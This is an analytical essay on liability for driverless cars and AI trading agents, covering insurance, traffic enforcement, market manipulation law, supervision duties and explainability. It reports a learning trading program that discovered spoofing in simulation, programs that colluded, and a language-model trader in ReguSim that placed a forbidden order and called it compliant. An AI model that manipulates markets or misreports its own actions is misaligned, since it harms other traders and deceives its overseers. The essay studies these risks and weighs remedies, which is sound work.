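Insurers mostly treat driverless cars as a promising risk on which they have too little data. One study cited in the British consultation found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo supplied the data, and other companies' cars may do worse. In January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its per-mile rate while Tesla's supervised driving software is in use. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that electric cars had become expensive to insure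 partly because insurers lacked data, and asked for clarity early enough to prevent the same problem with driverless cars.

US states generally still apply ordinary rules about negligence and defective products to autonomous vehicles. These rules are manageable after a serious crash, when lawyers have a reason to investigate, but they work poorly for a broken wing mirror, because proving a software fault would cost far more than the repair. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first is better suited to small claims.

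In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department controls the company's permits. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator.

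A fixed fine has little effect on a company with thousands of cars. A human driver who collects enough penalty points loses her licence, and the equivalent for a fleet would be a limit on where or when it may operate. The Austin school district asked Waymo to accept such a limit near its school buses, without success.

### When a trading agent learns to manipulate

Legal responsibility for a road accident can usually be judged by whether someone was careless, but much of the law on market manipulation depends on what someone intended. Suppose a firm put Byrd's learner, which discovered spoofing in a simulated market, on a real exchange. The owner wanted a profit and the engineer rewarded the program for making one, but neither planned a false order. The program has a table of estimated rewards, which a jury is unlikely to regard as intent.

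*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) reports a legal scholar's view that, under US rules, a person who builds an AI trader that manipulates the market may not be held responsible if they didn't intend it to. The problem extends beyond spoofing, because US prosecutors and regulators also use a general ban on securities fraud and the wire fraud statute. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement attorneys analyze AI's impact on financial markets and trading regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud when an algorithm developed the trading pattern by itself.

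Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four ways automated trading can relate to manipulation. A program may be the victim, like those Coscia deceived. An ordinary program may have unwanted side effects. A person may use a program to manipulate on purpose, as Coscia did. Or a program may arrive at misconduct by itself. An intent-based ban is hard to apply mainly in the last case. Azzutti and Stiehl, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that traditional tests of intent and causation may fail for autonomous programs whose decisions nobody can explain. They also note that most trading systems still combine people and machines, so a court can often examine a person's intentions.

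The gap is also narrower than it first appears. An exchange's monitoring tool may flag the trading pattern, as ICE's did with Coscia. If the firm is warned and leaves the program running, it can no longer claim ignorance, and recklessness is enough to violate some rules.

A firm's responsibility also depends on how it trained its program. A firm that trains its program in a market that reacts to the program's orders, and not just on recorded prices, creates conditions in which manipulation is profitable. After a decade of published experiments, the firm should expect the program to learn to manipulate. It could therefore have foreseen the manipulation even if it didn't intend it. Matthias's argument is weak for the same reason.

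### Judging harm instead of intent

If intent is the obstacle, lawmakers could define manipulation by its effect on the market. Azzutti (2022) proposes such a "harm-centric" definition in *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*. It would easily cover Byrd's learner, which cost the fast traders so much in the simulation.

The main objection to such a rule is that it would also cover people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who buys a lot of shares quickly moves the price, as did the fund whose sales preceded the Flash Crash. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox and Glosten (2018) report that US federal courts are sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation, and that scholars disagree about whether manipulation is even possible in principle.

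Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 trading days from many firms, and manipulation took place on 100 of them. Its test for harmful patterns catches 95 percent of the manipulative days and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. The test would flag 95 manipulative days and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of the flagged days would be honest. The requirement of intent currently filters out most of these false positives.

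Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein discussed a milder version of this problem in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, after the CFTC received broader powers following the 2008 financial crisis. They approved of the lower standards of proof but warned that the new rules were so broad that they invited abuse, and they wanted much more economic analysis of each claim.

Criminal law poses another difficulty because prison is usually for people who meant to do wrong or knowingly took a serious risk. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites a warning that removing intent from the rules is not straightforward, particularly in criminal law. It also notes that most US laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as key evidence. Removing intent from a statute might therefore have less effect in practice than reformers hope.

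Azzutti's proposal allows for some of this because it has several layers of liability, including criminal and administrative. A legislature could still require intent for prison, but not for orders to stop trading or hand back profits. A mistaken order would still harm an honest firm, but much less than a conviction would.

Programs also make a better test possible, because an investigator can rerun a program in a simulated market where the other traders ignore its unfilled orders. A court can't rerun Coscia's morning to see whether he would have placed his large orders if they had no effect on other traders. If the program's profit disappears in the simulation, it probably came from deception. A program with a good forecast would keep most of its profit. The result depends on how well the simulator imitates the other traders, and some honest strategies also respond to the reactions of others,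 so the test should count as evidence and not as the definition of an offence.

Collusion is a harder case. Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because people were thought to have great difficulty sustaining collusion without them. Learning programs can sustain it without either, at least in simulations, and he concludes that the regulatory approach may have to change. He doesn't propose a specific rule, and it isn't obvious what that rule would be. The programs in his experiments raised their profits by trading cautiously, which is lawful and often wise, and a court could hardly order a speculator to buy more aggressively. It would be more practical to require firms to test each program against copies of itself and change any that settle into trading cautiously together.

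### Supervision and stricter duties for learning systems

Regulators could instead punish the firm for failing to supervise its program. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* suggests requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. The author trained a trading program in an artificial market with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable versions of a strategy and varies them. The experiment tested whether the program would discover manipulation its builder never intended, and the author took the result as a reason for regulation.

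Regulators can already enforce supervision rules without proving intent. The SEC fined Knight Capital for inadequate controls, although nobody at the firm intended the faulty trades. Azzutti and Stiehl add that trading algorithms must already be predictable, controllable and explainable, at least on paper.

Under this approach, a firm that trades honestly is safe from liability as long as it has proper controls, but "proper" is hard to define. Regulators can use a vague duty to condemn any firm after something goes wrong, but a detailed checklist lets firms comply on paper without controlling their programs well. A firm that met every requirement may also owe its victims nothing if its program still manipulates the market. The duty is hardest to apply to private customers with trading agents, because they have no compliance staff and Robinhood states that it does not monitor the agents its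 customers connect. Only the broker can see every order, so it should probably carry most of the duty.

Penalties must also be large enough to deter. With 1,500-share bids, Byrd's learner made about $121,000 a day in simulation, or roughly $30 million over 250 trading days. If the chance of detection were one in five, getting caught would have to cost more than $150 million to deter a firm that cared only about money. Knight paid $12 million. Real profits from spoofing would probably be far smaller than in the simulation, but the penalty would still have to exceed the profit divided by the chance of detection. *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime* similarly argues that the EU's current liability rules can fail to deter manipulation by AI.

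Azzutti proposes raising the chance of detection with "bounty-hunters", private parties who help enforce the rules. This could work well in markets, where rival firms hold detailed data and have a motive to look for violations. But these firms would also have a motive to accuse competitors whose lawful trading hurts them, so regulators would have to reject weak claims quickly.

He also proposes special duties for AI trading, based on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. The duties would apply from a system's design to its retirement. Singling out AI departs from technology neutrality, the principle that the same rule should apply whatever tool a trader uses. One good reason to do so is that a program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passed its tests. But the two best-documented failures in this field, Coscia's spoofing and Knight's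 runaway orders, came from hand-written programs. If only learning systems faced the stricter duties, firms would have a reason to describe their software as something else. Rules triggered by what a program can do, such as sending orders without approval or changing its own strategy, would be harder to avoid.

Of these proposals, the duty to supervise has the best balance of benefits and risks. It puts pressure on the people who can prevent the harm, and the worst error it could lead to is fining a firm that was careful enough. A definition based on harm could be used alongside it to recover profits, once investigators can reliably distinguish manipulation from an honest trade that moved the price.

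### Recorded reasons as evidence

A machine that reasons explicitly about ethics could make it easier to assign responsibility, because it can record which norms it applied and how it ranked them. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze connect explanations from driverless cars to accountability, which they describe as being called "to account" to someone. A passenger may want a one-sentence explanation, while an investigator needs the sensor readings, the options the car considered and their scores.

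Suppose a car with a rulebook crosses a solid line and hits a motorcyclist. If its record shows that it never detected the motorcycle, investigators will examine the sensors. If the record shows that it detected the motorcycle but ranked getting past a blocked lane above avoiding the danger, they will ask who chose that ranking. The record lets them trace responsibility to a person or a department rather than the car, as meaningful human control requires.

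A recorded reason is useful only if it produced the choice. The aircraft program that ranks kinds of harm decides by comparing violations, so a record of that comparison can't differ from the actual reason. Omeiza and Kunze's guidance covers generating explanations from data on what the car perceived and did. Such an explanation can describe the scene accurately and still miss the factors the planner used. Language models' explanations are even less reliable. In *ReguSim*, for example, the trader called a forbidden order compliant.

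Investigators can check a stated reason by changing the situation. If a car's record lists a cyclist as the reason it braked, they can delete the cyclist from the recorded data and run the software again. If the car still brakes, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. A language model's output may vary between runs, so they would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the model makes the same decision. If a trading agent's stated reason for cancelling an order is a news report, but it cancels in 90 of 100 runs with the report and 88 of 100 without it, the report had little effect on the decision.

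This test also works on a neural network that produces no explanation of its decisions, which weakens the case for requiring explicit reasoning for accountability. Investigators do need the data and the software version that was running at the time. In the Florida case, Tesla said it couldn't find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer.

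Companies may also prefer not to have clear records. Written plans and a programmer's testimony helped convict spoofers, and a rulebook that ranked avoiding delay above a cyclist's safety would be damaging in court. A firm with an opaque network has no such document. The companies that explain their machines most clearly will be the easiest to sue unless regulators require records from everyone or count missing records against a firm.

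### Britain's decision on explainability

The British government considered making explainability one of its safety principles for self-driving vehicles and decided against it. In its 2025 call for evidence, the government called explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety" and expected it to help both regulators and the no-blame inspectors. But it also described explainability as a developing area of research and said the wider regulations might set out what companies have to provide.

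Of the 61 people and organisations that answered the relevant question, 61 percent agreed with the government and 26 percent disagreed. The question also covered cyber security and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so these figures don't measure support for leaving out explainability. According to the published summary of responses, *Automated vehicles*, those who wanted an explainability principle said the public must understand why a vehicle acted as it did before they can trust it. They also feared that leaving the principle out would weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make fairness harder to ensure. The government kept to its decision in June 2026.

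Leaving explanation out of the ten draft principles was reasonable, because they are for judging how a vehicle drives, and a vehicle can drive well without explaining itself. A principle on explanation might also have rewarded companies for fluent explanations that had little to do with how their vehicles made decisions. But the objectors are right that somebody has to set the requirement. Inspectors can't recover data after a crash if the vehicle never stored it, so the duty to store it has to be in force before the first authorised vehicles carry passengers.
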